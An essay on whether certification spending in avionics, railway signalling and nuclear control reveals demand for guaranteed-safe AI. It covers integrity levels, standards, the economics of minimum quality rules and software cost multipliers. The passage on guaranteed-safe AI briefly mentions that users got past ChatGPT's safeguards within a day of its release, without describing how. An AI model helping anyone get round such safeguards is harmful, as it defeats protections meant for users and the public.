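# Certification costs in avionics, railways and nuclear control as evidence of demand for assured AI

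## What integrity levels are and who requires them

Aircraft, railways and nuclear power stations depend on software whose failure could kill people, and the companies that make this software spend heavily on evidence that it will behave safely. Some people infer that buyers value such evidence and would also pay for guaranteed-safe AI, meaning AI with a checkable, quantitative guarantee that it meets a safety specification. The inference is fairly strong if buyers wanted the evidence for its own sake, but much weaker if a regulator required it.

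Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system will behave safely. Certification is formal acceptance, by an authority or an accredited body, that a product meets stated requirements. A company can have substantial assurance that no authority reviews, and it may seek certification while caring about little beyond the certificate. In all three industries, the two are connected by the integrity level, a grade that sets how much rigour a function needs according to the harm its failure could cause. Applying full rigour to every function would be unaffordable, so engineers grade the functions and concentrate their effort where failure would do the most harm.

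### From a hazard to a level

Engineers settle the level by analysing the whole system before anyone writes code. IEC 61508, an international standard for the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems, contains the generic version of the method. *Processes for Software in Safety Critical Systems* (Benediktsson, Hunter and McGettrick, 2001) describes how analysts start from the "equipment under control", the machine or plant that could do the harm. They draw its boundary, list its hazards and quantify the risks. They might use event trees, which trace what could follow from an initial fault, or failure mode and effects analysis, which covers how each component could fail and what would happen next. Then they try to remove each hazard, failing that to reduce it, and failing that to control it. British safety law adds the principle that risk must be as low as reasonably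 practicable, so a company has to take a further precaution where its cost is manageable.

Protective functions must reduce the risk of the equipment without protection to a tolerable level. The safety integrity level, or SIL, measures the required reduction on a scale from 1 to 4, with 4 the highest.

Suppose, as an invented example, that pressure in a vessel would exceed the safe limit once in ten years, and that the company can tolerate a rupture once in 50,000 years. An automatic shutdown function then has to fail on no more than one demand in 5,000, a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is SIL 3. If the company adds a mechanical relief valve that independently deals with nine out of ten of these events, the shutdown function may fail ten times as often, 2 × 10⁻³ per demand, and SIL 2 is enough. The hazard is the same, but the required level is lower because it applies to one function in a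 particular design.

IEC 61508 has two scales. One gives the average probability of failure each time a function is needed, and applies to functions that act only when something goes wrong. The other gives the probability of failure per hour, for functions in continuous or frequent use. Benediktsson and colleagues give the protection system of a nuclear power plant as an example of the first kind of function. The bands below are from their table for the 1998–2000 edition.

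| Level | Failure probability per demand (low-demand operation) | Failure probability per hour (continuous or high-demand operation) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Each figure in the right-hand column is the left-hand figure divided by 10,000, and 10,000 hours is a little over a year, so the two scales agree for a function that has to act about once a year. At the top level, SIL 4, a function in continuous use should fail dangerously no more than about once in 11,000 years.

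Railways reach a level by a similar route. CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, publishes the railway software standard EN 50716, *Railway Applications* (2023). Its introduction refers to a companion series, EN 50126, for the steps: identify the hazards, work out the necessary risk reduction, write safety requirements for the safeguards, choose an architecture, and divide the requirements among subsystems until each piece of software has its level. CENELEC declines to give guidance on which level suits a given risk, and it lists social and economic considerations among the factors that affect the choice. Suppliers, customers and assessors therefore have some room to argue about the level, and the supplier will usually have a financial reason to argue for a lower one.

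Avionics has its own scale, the software level or design assurance level (DAL), which runs from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where failure has no effect on safety. A system safety assessment sets the level before developers apply the software standard, DO-178C.

### How the level sets the work

In DO-178C, a higher level means more objectives to meet. The counts below come from Rapita Systems, which sells software verification tools and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Some objectives must be met "with independence", meaning that the people who verify a piece of software are not the people who developed it. Rapita's figures for these are worth checking against the standard itself.

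| Level | Worst effect of failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence | Testing the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | Modified condition/decision coverage; check that the compiled code corresponds to the source |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | Decision coverage |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | Statement coverage; abnormal inputs; data and control coupling |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | Tests covering every requirement |
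| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | None |

The number of objectives rises most between levels D and C, from 26 to 62. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but that difference understates the extra effort, because level A also requires independent people for twelve more objectives and a harder kind of test. Statement coverage means that the tests execute every line at least once. Decision coverage means that every branching decision comes out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires the team to show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself.

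Decision coverage of "A and (B or C)" takes only two tests, one where the whole expression is true and one where it is false, and these can both pass even if the programmer forgot about C. MC/DC requires a pair of tests for each condition, in which only that condition changes and the outcome changes with it. For this example, four well-chosen tests are enough, out of eight possible combinations. Having to do this for every decision in a flight control program, while tracing each test back to a written requirement and each requirement down to code, helps explain where the effort goes. The cost is harder to establish, and published figures disagree.

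EN 50716 has five grades, from Basic Integrity up through SIL 1 to SIL 4, and an annex of tables that ranks software techniques for each grade. SIL 1 and SIL 2 require the same techniques, and SIL 3 and SIL 4 share another set. A railway supplier therefore faces three sets of software techniques rather than five, and one that must already reach SIL 3 gains little on the software side by avoiding SIL 4. This applies only to software, not to the hardware or the rest of the safety argument. The standard also specifies nine roles, including designer, tester, verifier, validator and assessor, and sets rules for how independent of one another the people filling them must be.

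Part 3 of IEC 61508 treats software in much the same way, recommending more specific and more stringent processes, activities and techniques as the SIL rises. Even at SIL 1, a team must write a safety requirements specification, a validation plan, an architecture description and integration test specifications. Benediktsson and colleagues compared these requirements with a scale for the maturity of a company's development process, which runs from 0 (incomplete) to 5 (optimising). They concluded that even SIL 1 needs a managed process (level 2), and postulated level 3 for SIL 3 and level 4 for SIL 4.

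The difference between the failure probabilities and the evidence provided for software matters for any comparison with AI. A probability such as 10⁻⁹ per hour is a target for the system, not a measurement of the software, and no practical test campaign could run long enough to confirm it. CENELEC acknowledges in the introduction to EN 50716 that nobody yet knows how to prove that a safety-related program of any real complexity is free of faults, especially faults in the specification and design. Software teams instead provide evidence that they followed the methods the profession associates with the required integrity level. One method they can choose is formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a design or program satisfies a written specification.

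### What each standard is in law

These documents get their force from the authorities, contracts and courts that rely on them, since none is a statute. How this happens differs by industry.

DO-178C is an accepted means of meeting airworthiness rules. According to Rapita, industry professionals wrote it with little government oversight. Even so, it is the primary document that the American, European and Canadian aviation authorities (the FAA, EASA and Transport Canada) use to approve software in commercial aircraft. It has also become the usual basis for military avionics worldwide. An applicant could in principle satisfy an authority some other way, but the aircraft cannot enter commercial service without approval, and the authorities already know how to judge software against DO-178C.

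IEC 61508 is further from the law. It is a generic standard that committees use as the basis for sector standards. Benediktsson and colleagues still expected that following it might help to clear an engineer of negligence after a disaster, since it records what the profession regards as good practice. A company that adopts it for that reason is not responding to a licensing requirement, but its motive is still partly legal. This case falls between free demand and a mandate, which is a legal or licensing requirement that must be met before anyone may sell or operate the product.

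Nuclear plants mainly follow nuclear-specific standards. IEC 61513 covers instrumentation and control systems important to safety, and IEC 60880 covers the software that performs the most safety-critical functions. National licensing rules take precedence over both. The operator needs a licence, and the national regulator decides what evidence it will accept, so requirements for the same control system can differ between countries.

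Railway software is moving from EN 50128, for years the reference standard for control and protection software, to EN 50716:2023, which also replaces EN 50657, the equivalent for software on board rolling stock. CENELEC approved the new text on 30 October 2023 and gave its members three years to withdraw conflicting national standards. The Slovak standards office accordingly announced that its edition of EN 50128 would end on 30 October 2026. That date seems to have held, since the catalogue entry for CENELEC's *EN 50128:2011* (2011) marks it as withdrawn from that day. Some countries moved much sooner. EVS (2020), the Estonian standards body, lists its consolidated 2020 edition as withdrawn from 1 December 2023.

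Cost records from EN 50128 projects should still be a fair guide to the work that EN 50716 involves. CENELEC rewrote the requirements on organisation for readability while keeping the options "broadly unchanged", moved the tables of techniques closer to the phases of a project, and added guidance on modelling and on mixing components of different levels. Neither standard is meant to be retrospective, so existing systems have to meet the new one in full only when someone makes major modifications to them. The companion standards are changing too. CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026) is a new edition of the standard for safety-related signalling electronics, and the British version of the 2018 edition stays in force beside it until 31 May 2029.

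Directive 2016/797 sets essential requirements for the interoperability of the European rail system. The European Commission asks standards bodies for standards to support these requirements, then publishes references to the ones it accepts. According to a recital in one of the Commission's decisions, a component that conforms to such a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The current list is in the Commission's *Décision d’exécution (UE) 2023/2584 de la Commission* (2023), in its consolidated version of April 2026. It has included EN 50716 since a decision of March 2025 and does not include EN 50128. Suppliers who don't follow a listed standard have to show that they meet the requirements without the presumption, which is a strong reason to follow the standard even when it isn't mandatory.

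It is less clear who ends up paying for certification than who requires it. CENELEC's EN 50128 excludes commercial issues from its scope and leaves them to the contract. The supplier or the operator generally pays first and then tries to recover the money through prices.

| Industry | Who demands compliance | Main standards | Who pays first, and who may pay in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics | Aviation authorities (FAA, EASA, Transport Canada and others) | DO-178C | Equipment maker; then aircraft builders, airlines and passengers |
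| Railway signalling | Rail authorities applying EU and national law; railway customers in their contracts | EN 50716 (formerly EN 50128), with EN 50126 and EN 50129 | Signalling supplier; then infrastructure managers and often taxpayers |
| Nuclear control | National nuclear regulators, through the licence | IEC 61513, IEC 60880, national rules | Plant operator and its suppliers; then electricity customers |
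| Other industrial systems | Customers, insurers and safety law, varying by country | IEC 61508 or a sector standard derived from it | Equipment maker or plant operator; then their customers |

In the first three rows, the buyer of the finished product is also subject to the rule, or depends on somebody who is. An airline's insistence on certified avionics is not enough to show that it cares about safety, because it could not fly the aircraft without them.

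Universal Signalling, a British company founded in 2022, writes its signalling products mainly in Rust, a programming language that rules out many memory errors by design. In September 2026, Ferrocene's *Bringing Rust to Safety-Critical Railway Signaling* (2026) announced that the team behind Ferrocene, a version of the Rust tools qualified for safety work, will prepare a certification package for the company under EN 50716. Universal Signalling's chief technology officer, Nicholas Wright, calls Rust the obvious choice for railway safety, but says that without adequate certification and qualification "it cannot be deployed in real-world applications". This is a press release, and both companies gain from its message. Still, Universal Signalling seems to have chosen Rust on its engineering merits, and it needs the package to be allowed to use it.

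### What guaranteed-safe AI would be

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a guaranteed-safe system by three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain about them. A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

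Suppose an AI controller sets the routes for trains at a junction. The specification might be that two trains never occupy the same section of track. The world model would contain the layout, how the trains brake, and how points and sensors fail. The verifier would have to show that no decision by the controller leads to two trains in one section in any situation the model allows. If the model omits leaves on the line, the trains can collide even if the proof is flawless. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore ask that the world model cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and that it err on the side of caution where it can.

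They accept guarantees of different strengths. The strongest is a formal proof that the system will always meet the specification, for all inputs. Next is a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation. Where neither is available, they allow an estimate of such a limit that converges on the correct value as computation grows. They also want the specification to encode society's risk criteria, ideally chosen by collective deliberation, which resembles the tolerable-risk step in IEC 61508. In a footnote, they draw a related parallel by classing Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, the company's voluntary scheme for grading its models by danger, as a type of safety integrity level framework.

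An integrity level only partly resembles the guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind. It grades a function and prescribes the effort that goes into it, whereas their guarantee is a claim about how the finished system behaves. They doubt that testing can supply such a guarantee, and cite ChatGPT, whose safeguards users bypassed within a day of its release even though OpenAI had evaluated it for several months. A level A certificate would not count as a guarantee in their sense either, unless someone had added a specification, a model and a proof.

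They also use the older industries to support a narrower claim than the inference about demand. They observe that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices must pass exceptionally rigorous certification. They argue that AI systems at least as critical should be required to meet standards at least as strict, and that above some threshold of risk, developers should bear the burden of demonstrating safety. This argument for a mandate doesn't depend on airlines or railways wanting assurance that no authority required.

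Machine learning has barely entered the existing scheme. EVS's *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026) is the Estonian entry for a draft amendment on AI to the railway software standard. CENELEC held a public enquiry on the draft from 6 April to 5 June 2026. The drafters intend to clarify what the current text means for support tools and for uses that don't affect safety, without changing the technical requirements. They saw no basis yet for less restrictive provisions because railways have no mature and widely accepted standards for verifying and validating AI in safety-critical roles.

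## What spending on certification can and cannot reveal about demand

A railway signalling supplier might pay for certification because its customers want safe signals, or because the rules bar it from selling uncertified ones. Its accounts would look the same in both cases. The first step in working out when an outsider could tell them apart is to consider what the supplier would do without the rule.

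### The floor argument

More rigorous assurance adds to development costs, but it may raise the price that buyers will pay or prevent an expensive failure. A company that maximises profit keeps adding rigour until the next step would cost more than it earns or saves. This is the company's preferred level of rigour, *a*.

Now suppose a regulator forbids sales below some level *m*. If *a* is above *m*, the company carries on as before. If *a* is below *m*, it has to climb to *m* or leave the market, and it will stop at *m* because every further step loses money. So, for any product that stays on the market:

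observed level = max(*a*, *m*)

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) derives the same result for an AI developer whose model must pass an audit. The developer invests the auditor's minimum or the amount it would have chosen anyway, whichever is larger. In aviation, the statute behind the FAA's rules directs it to prescribe "minimum standards" for the design and performance of aircraft. Savage (2021), in *Economics of Transportation Safety*, points out that companies are free to exceed them.

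If every company is exactly at *m*, we can infer from the spending only that each one's preferred level is *m* or lower, possibly much lower, and that the product earns enough to cover the cost of certification.

In a hypothetical example, a company plans to sell 1,000 cockpit displays. Each costs $60,000 to make and would sell for $100,000 with ordinary commercial testing, so the company would earn $40 million before development costs. Development costs $10 million with ordinary testing, $30 million with certification to the required level, and $40 million with more rigour than the rule requires. The table shows the company's profit in millions of dollars for four kinds of buyer.

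| Buyers | Extra they would pay per display, certified / above the rule | Profit, ordinary testing | Profit, certified | Profit, above the rule | Choice without a rule | Choice with a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | $0 / $0 | 30 | 10 | 0 | Ordinary testing | Certified |
| Mildly interested | $15,000 / $18,000 | 30 | 25 | 18 | Ordinary testing | Certified |
| Keen | $25,000 / $30,000 | 30 | 35 | 30 | Certified | Certified |
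| Very keen | $25,000 / $40,000 | 30 | 35 | 40 | Above the rule | Above the rule |

With the rule in force, the company spends $30 million and records $20 million of certification cost whether its buyers are indifferent, mildly interested or keen, although the extra they would pay for the whole run ranges from nothing to $25 million. The selling price doesn't show how much buyers value certification either, because nobody can legally buy the uncertified display and compare. Prices may also rise because every competitor has to bear the same cost.

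We can infer from the $30 million that the displays are worth at least $30 million more to buyers than they cost to make. But that is what buyers would pay for displays they are allowed to install, which may have little to do with how much they care about assurance.

Sales volume also affects which products get certified. If the company expected to sell only 600 displays to indifferent buyers, it would earn $24 million before development costs. That would leave a profit of $14 million without the rule and a loss of $6 million with it, so the company would drop the project under the rule. Cost records therefore contain only products whose sales could cover certification as well as development, which makes them biased evidence of whether the industry can afford certification.

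The formula also assumes that *a* doesn't change when the rule is introduced, which isn't always true. Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, modelled an industry where companies choose quality first and then compete on price. A minimum standard forces low-quality sellers to improve, which makes them closer rivals of the high-quality sellers. The high-quality sellers then raise their own quality to reduce price competition, even though they already met the standard.

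A safety rule for one company in a supply chain can lead another to do less. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist who adapts its product for one field. If the regulator sets a weak safety minimum for the specialist alone, the developer can invest very little in safety, knowing that the specialist will have to reach the minimum anyway. The final product can then be less safe than with no regulation. Aircraft and railways also have long supply chains, so a rise in one company's certification spending does not necessarily mean that total effort rose by as much.

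### What a company gets for its money

Buyers' willingness to pay only partly determines *a*. A company may also want assurance for its own reasons, which count as demand if it would act on them without a mandate.

The simplest private reason to certify is to avoid losses. Savage notes that where safety is low, spending on prevention can pay for itself through fewer crashes. To continue the invented example, suppose a serious software fault would cost the display maker $200 million in repairs and lost orders, and certification cuts the chance of one from 3% to 1%. The expected saving is $4 million. Suppose also that reusing the evidence in the next display saves $5 million, a better reputation adds $2 million in later sales, and a record of following a recognised standard is worth $1 million as a defence in court. These benefits total $12 million, but certification costs $20 million, so the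 company would still refuse to pay for it unless buyers added $8,000 per display. Without these private reasons, buyers would have to add $20,000.

Reputation is an imperfect safeguard for buyers. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) observes that software sellers try to maintain some minimum quality because their reputation affects future sales. It also warns that when buyers rely heavily on brands, new companies struggle to prove that their products are good. Reputation protects buyers least when a company is in financial trouble. According to Savage, carriers close to bankruptcy may cut safety spending while still charging the prices of a safe carrier, and some may care less about a future crash because they couldn't pay the damages.

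A company's motive for seeking certification may also affect how much assurance the money buys. *ISO 9000 among Australian companies* (Jones, Arndt and Kustin, 1997) found that companies that sought certification to this quality management standard because outsiders expected it reported fewer benefits than companies that wanted to improve their own performance. The study relied on companies' perceptions, and ISO 9000 is much less demanding than DO-178C, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a dollar of compliance spending buys as much justified confidence as a dollar spent voluntarily.

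### Why private demand may be too low

Economists have two main reasons to expect companies and their customers to buy less assurance than it is worth to society.

One is harm to people outside the transaction. When a train carrying chemicals derails, it harms people living beside the line, who had no part in choosing the brakes or signalling. Courts can make the railway pay, but Savage notes that the law may not let victims recover all their losses and that the responsible company may not have the money.

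Buyers often can't see quality before they buy. Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* how this can prevent trade, using the example of used cars ("lemons" are the bad ones). Suppose that the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so they must all have the same price. If that price is 1, only owners of cars below quality 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has quality 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. If the price falls to 0.75, the better of the remaining cars leave the market and the average falls again. At any price, the cars on offer are worth on average only three quarters of that price to buyers, so no cars are sold.

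The same reasoning applies to software. A buyer who can't distinguish a carefully verified program from a sloppy one will pay only for average assurance, so a supplier that spends more gets little back. The National Research Council's committee made this argument for dependable software, citing Akerlof. It recommended that suppliers open their claims and evidence to inspection, and suggested that wider use of warranties would help. It said that customers who lack the time or expertise to judge the evidence need an independent third party to do it, and gave Europe's railway inspection bodies as a working example.

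How well the argument fits depends on who is buying. An aircraft builder, unlike a passenger, has engineers who can demand a supplier's test records and read them. Savage rated six kinds of market failure for different forms of transport, from one star (limited) to three (substantial). He gave poor information three stars for commercial passenger transport and one for rail freight, air freight and pipelines. Harm to outsiders has nearly the reverse pattern, with one star for passenger transport, two for rail freight and three for pipelines. These are one economist's summary judgements, but they suggest that aviation's main problem is passengers' lack of information, and that for freight railways harm to people beside the track is a bigger problem than poor information.

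Even if buyers want quality and would pay for it, the market may not produce it. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, found that price competition can remove the premium that gives companies a reason to maintain quality. *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (2011) describes another problem, which Michael Spence identified in 1975. Unregulated companies cater to the marginal customer, who is barely willing to buy, and ignore how much the average customer would value better quality.

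Leland (1979) showed that a minimum quality standard can make society better off in some markets where buyers can't judge quality, although it usually isn't the best conceivable solution. He added that an industry that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger agreed that lemons problems are general in such markets, but showed that under other assumptions about suppliers' costs, quality may not be too low and licensing may not help.

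Later results depend just as much on assumptions. In Ronnen's model, where companies compete on price, all consumers gain from a standard. Valletti's *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (2000) assumes that companies compete on quantity, and finds that a mildly restrictive standard always reduces total welfare. Theory alone therefore can't establish that the existing levels of the standards for aircraft or railways are worth what they cost.

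### Is a mandate itself demand?

One reply to the floor argument is that compliance spending reflects public demand for assurance that individuals can't express through their own purchases. A passenger can't order a safer autopilot for one seat, or check whether the airline's claims about it are true. People who want safe aircraft therefore have to act together, which they do by electing governments that require safety for everybody.

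Akerlof made a similar argument about health insurance for Americans over 65. Each might be willing to pay the expected cost of their own care, yet no insurer could afford to offer a policy, because at any price it would attract too many of the sickest people. He compared the case for public insurance with the textbook case for public spending on roads. The lack of an insurance market would not show that older people didn't want insurance, and passengers may likewise want certified software even though they have never bought any.

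In the display example, certification costs the company $20 million and brings it $12 million. Suppose passengers and people on the ground value the reduction in risk at $15 million but have no way to judge it or pay for it. The total benefit is $27 million, so a rule requiring certification leaves society $7 million better off, even though no company would have certified voluntarily. If they value it at only $3 million, the rule leaves society $5 million worse off, and the company still spends $20 million. We can't tell from the existence of a mandate which case applies unless the people who wrote it compared the costs with what the public would pay.

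Rule-makers sometimes weigh the benefits of a safety standard against its costs. Savage says that economists have long helped set standards this way, putting a money value on injuries avoided, though he warns that a standard can still end up too low or unreasonably high. Aviation's main numerical targets were chosen differently. According to the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, its guidance on the safety of aircraft systems, the agency first attached probabilities to system failures in 1982, when designers were adding more safety-critical functions. Its main aim was to stop these additions from raising the chance of a catastrophic accident. The International Federation of Airworthiness relates the objective of one fatal accident per million hours to the length of a human life, since 100 years is about 876,000 hours. Neither approach starts from what anyone would pay for safety, though both are sensible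 ways to choose a target and passengers would probably approve of them.

Certification requirements reflect bargaining among specialists as well as the wishes of the public. The FAA based its latest changes on recommendations from advisory working groups, and industry professionals wrote DO-178C. Leland's result gives a reason to be wary here, because established suppliers may like a strict standard that keeps out cheaper rivals. But the same suppliers also have good reason to keep requirements down, since they have to pay for the evidence on every new product.

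I think the reply is right that people want someone to make sure aircraft are safe. Savage notes that society goes on demanding more transport safety despite large improvements over the past half century. But this is demand for a general outcome, and it doesn't show that the public would choose level A over level B at the prices companies pay. It also becomes demand for a supplier's services only once a law is in place. A company hoping to sell assurance in an unregulated market therefore can't rely on it, although a legislator deciding whether to regulate that market could reasonably do so.

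### Four observations that would separate demand from compliance

Spending above the required level is the most direct sign of demand, and in the table only the very keen buyers produce it, but it can have other explanations. In Ronnen's model, high-quality sellers exceed the standard by more once it exists, so some of their extra spending is a response to the mandate. Companies may also do more than the law requires to head off stricter laws. Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019) describes research on whether companies regulate themselves to reduce support for regulation. A supplier might also aim slightly above the requirement to be sure of passing.

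Companies that spend only enough to meet the required level may still value further assurance. Houde (2018), in *Bunching with the Stars*, studied Energy Star, a voluntary American label for energy-efficient products. Manufacturers' models bunched at the label's requirement, even though buyers paid more for labelled refrigerators. In *The Incidence of Coarse Certification*, Houde explains that a pass-or-fail label may cause too much bunching and crowd out better products. Integrity levels are coarse in the same way, since a system that greatly exceeds SIL 2 but falls short of SIL 3 is still SIL 2. Evidence of companies choosing a whole level above the one their hazard analysis calls for would be more informative.

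When no rule requires certification, a company that pays for it does so for its own reasons or its customers'. That spending is good evidence of demand if there really is no rule. But a component maker with no regulator may sell to a plant operator that has one, expect a law within a few years, or be worried mainly about lawsuits and insurance. A lack of purchases is harder to interpret, because buyers may not want assurance, or may want it but be unable to tell good products from bad, as in Akerlof's market for lemons.

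A price premium for certification can be measured only where certified and uncertified versions are both on sale. In Houde's refrigerator data, the premium matched the average extra amount that consumers were willing to pay for certified models. An economist would want to find the same for assured software. But his earlier paper, *How Consumers Respond to Environmental Certification and the Value of Energy Information* (2014), found that some buyers would pay far more for the label than the energy savings were worth, while others ignored it. A premium can therefore measure how much people like a certificate, which may differ from the value of what it certifies. By Kranton's argument, the lack of a premium doesn't prove a lack of demand either. A premium may also be too small to justify certification. If buyers of the invented displays would pay $15,000 more for certification, they clearly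 want it, but a company with no other reason to certify would need $20,000.

The closest thing to an experiment is how companies behave when a rule is introduced or relaxed. When the rule arrives, a display maker whose buyers are keen on certification changes nothing, because it was already certifying, while one with indifferent buyers spends another $20 million or abandons the product. If the rule goes away, the maker with keen buyers keeps certifying, and those with mildly interested or indifferent buyers go back to ordinary testing. When every company meets only the required minimum, no other observation separates keen buyers from mildly interested ones.

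Comparing certification before and after a rule changes can be misleading. Companies often start work before a rule takes effect, so they appear to be certifying voluntarily. After a repeal, they may keep certifying because they have already trained the staff and bought the tools, or because old contracts still refer to the standard. Products designed from scratch after the repeal are therefore better evidence than existing ones. Rules that exempt some products, perhaps below a certain weight or price, avoid part of this problem because exempt and covered products can be compared at the same time. A company that only wanted access to the market would try to design its product to fall just below the cut-off, while one that wanted assurance for its own sake would pay little attention to it.

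## How much the highest software levels cost

In the invented example of the cockpit displays, certification tripled the cost of development. Published estimates of the cost of real safety-critical software range from about a quarter more than ordinary software to more than ten times as much. A cost multiplier is the cost of building software to one level divided by the cost of building the same software to a stated baseline. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline, since the multiplier is far smaller when the baseline is careful industrial software than when it is code that merely works.

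The size of the multiplier affects what spending reveals about demand. If level A costs only a few per cent more than level B, a supplier that chooses level A voluntarily may just want to avoid an argument with the authority. If it costs twice as much, the choice is hard to explain unless the supplier or its customers value the extra assurance.

### What a general cost model predicts

COCOMO II is a model from the University of Southern California that turns the size of a program and a set of ratings into an estimate of effort. The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) gives the formula:

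effort = 2.94 × sizeᴱ × (all the effort multipliers, multiplied together)

E = 0.91 + 0.01 × (the sum of five scale factors)

Effort is in person-months of 152 hours, and size is in thousands of source lines of code (KSLOC). The 17 effort multipliers describe the product, the hardware, the staff and the project, and each equals 1.00 for a typical project. The five scale factors rate how familiar the work is, how much freedom the team has to depart from the requirements, how far it has dealt with the main risks, how well the people involved work together, and how mature the development process is. They are in the exponent, so their effect grows with program size. The researchers fitted the numbers to 161 projects. For an average project of 100 KSLOC, they set the exponent E at 1.15, which gives 587 person-months, or about 20 people for 30 months.

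One multiplier is for required reliability. It ranges from 0.82, where a failure would be a slight inconvenience, to 1.26, where a failure would risk human life, with 1.00 for moderate losses that are easy to recover. The highest rating therefore adds 26% to the effort on an otherwise typical project. Because there is no higher rating, a program that could injure one machine operator gets the same multiplier as one that could bring down an airliner. Benediktsson and colleagues suggested extending the model to take SILs into account, because the level clearly affects the effort.

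A safety-critical project has a higher reliability rating than a typical one, which multiplies the estimated effort by 1.26. It also needs far more documentation, for which the highest multiplier is 1.23, and it has to conform rigorously to its requirements, which raises one of the scale factors from 3.04 to 5.07. On a program of 100 KSLOC, the higher scale factor adds about 10% to the effort. Together, the three effects multiply effort by 1.26 × 1.23 × 1.10, or about 1.7.

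Benediktsson applied COCOMO to IEC 61508 in another paper and reached the same figure for SIL 3. Ganssle's *The Cost of Quality* (2012) gives that result as about 1.7 times the effort of a nominal product that isn't safety-critical. Ganssle doesn't explain which ratings produced the figure, so the match with the calculation above may be a coincidence.

Ganssle was more struck by another of Benediktsson's results, that a company with a mature development process can build SIL 3 software with no more effort than a nominal company needs for ordinary software. He measures maturity on the Capability Maturity Model, a scale from 1 (improvised) to 5 (continuously improving), and says schedules at level 4 are almost half the nominal length.

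The offset looks much smaller in Benediktsson, Hunter and McGettrick's table of how COCOMO II relates effort to maturity. Each figure is the effort relative to a company at level 5.

| Process maturity | 10 KSLOC | 100 KSLOC | 1,000 KSLOC | 10,000 KSLOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, lower half | 1.20 | 1.43 | 1.71 | 2.05 |
| Level 2 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.54 |
| Level 3 | 1.07 | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.33 |
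| Level 4 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.15 |

On a program of 100,000 lines, a company that rises from the bottom of the process maturity scale to level 4 cuts its effort multiplier from 1.43 to 1.07, a saving of 25%. That would lower a SIL 3 multiplier of 1.7 to about 1.3. On these values, the saving fully offsets the extra effort of SIL 3 only at about five million lines, which is enormous for a safety function.

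The comparison is also flawed because a mature company would save effort on its ordinary software as well as its high-integrity software. If it builds one program of each kind, the SIL 3 program still costs about 1.7 times as much as the ordinary one.

We also can't assume that the companies doing this work are mature. Benediktsson and colleagues looked at trials of a related scale, in which assessors rated real development processes. Of 31 engineering processes from projects that could threaten lives, 36% had reached level 3, the minimum the researchers had postulated for SIL 3. Only 10% had reached level 4, their minimum for SIL 4. The companies had volunteered, so they aren't a fair sample of the industry, but they seem more likely to be above average than below it.

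At least the older COCOMO figures also have a weak statistical basis. Critics of the original 1981 model pointed out in a National Academies Press book that Barry Boehm, who devised it, acknowledged that he hadn't developed it by statistical methods. They added that researchers often test such models on data sets with as many explanatory factors as projects, which makes it almost impossible to separate the factors' effects. COCOMO II is better in this respect, with 161 projects for 22 ratings. But safety-critical projects tend to have high ratings for reliability, documentation and complexity together, so it is still difficult to know how much each adds to the cost. The critics also noted that companies often refit the relationship between size and effort to their own records but leave the weights for individual factors unchanged. The USC Center for Software Engineering recommends refitting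 at least two constants, neither of which is the reliability multiplier.

### Lines of code per day

Another measure is how fast teams produce finished code at each level. In 2009, Eurocontrol, the European organisation for air traffic management, published a study of what it would cost to certify a future aircraft radio. *Cost of highly safety critical software* (Koopman, 2018) reports the study's ranges for "industry experience" under DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. The numbers are so low because the work on each line includes requirements, reviews and tests as well as typing. The last two columns are calculated from Koopman's figures, for an eight-hour day.

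| Level | Lines per day | Hours per line | Cost relative to level D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3–12 | 0.7–2.7 | 5.3–8.3 |
| B | 8–20 | 0.4–1.0 | 3.1–3.2 |
| C | 15–40 | 0.2–0.5 | 1.6–1.7 |
| D | 25–64 | 0.1–0.3 | 1 |

Comparing slow teams with slow teams and fast teams with fast teams, level A software costs five to eight times as much per line as level D software, and each step up in level adds at least 60% to the cost. The step from level B to level A is the most uncertain, multiplying the cost by between 1.7 and 2.7. The ranges of team speed at neighbouring levels overlap, so a fast team at level A can be quicker than a slow one at level B, but even the fastest level A team is slower than the slowest level C team.

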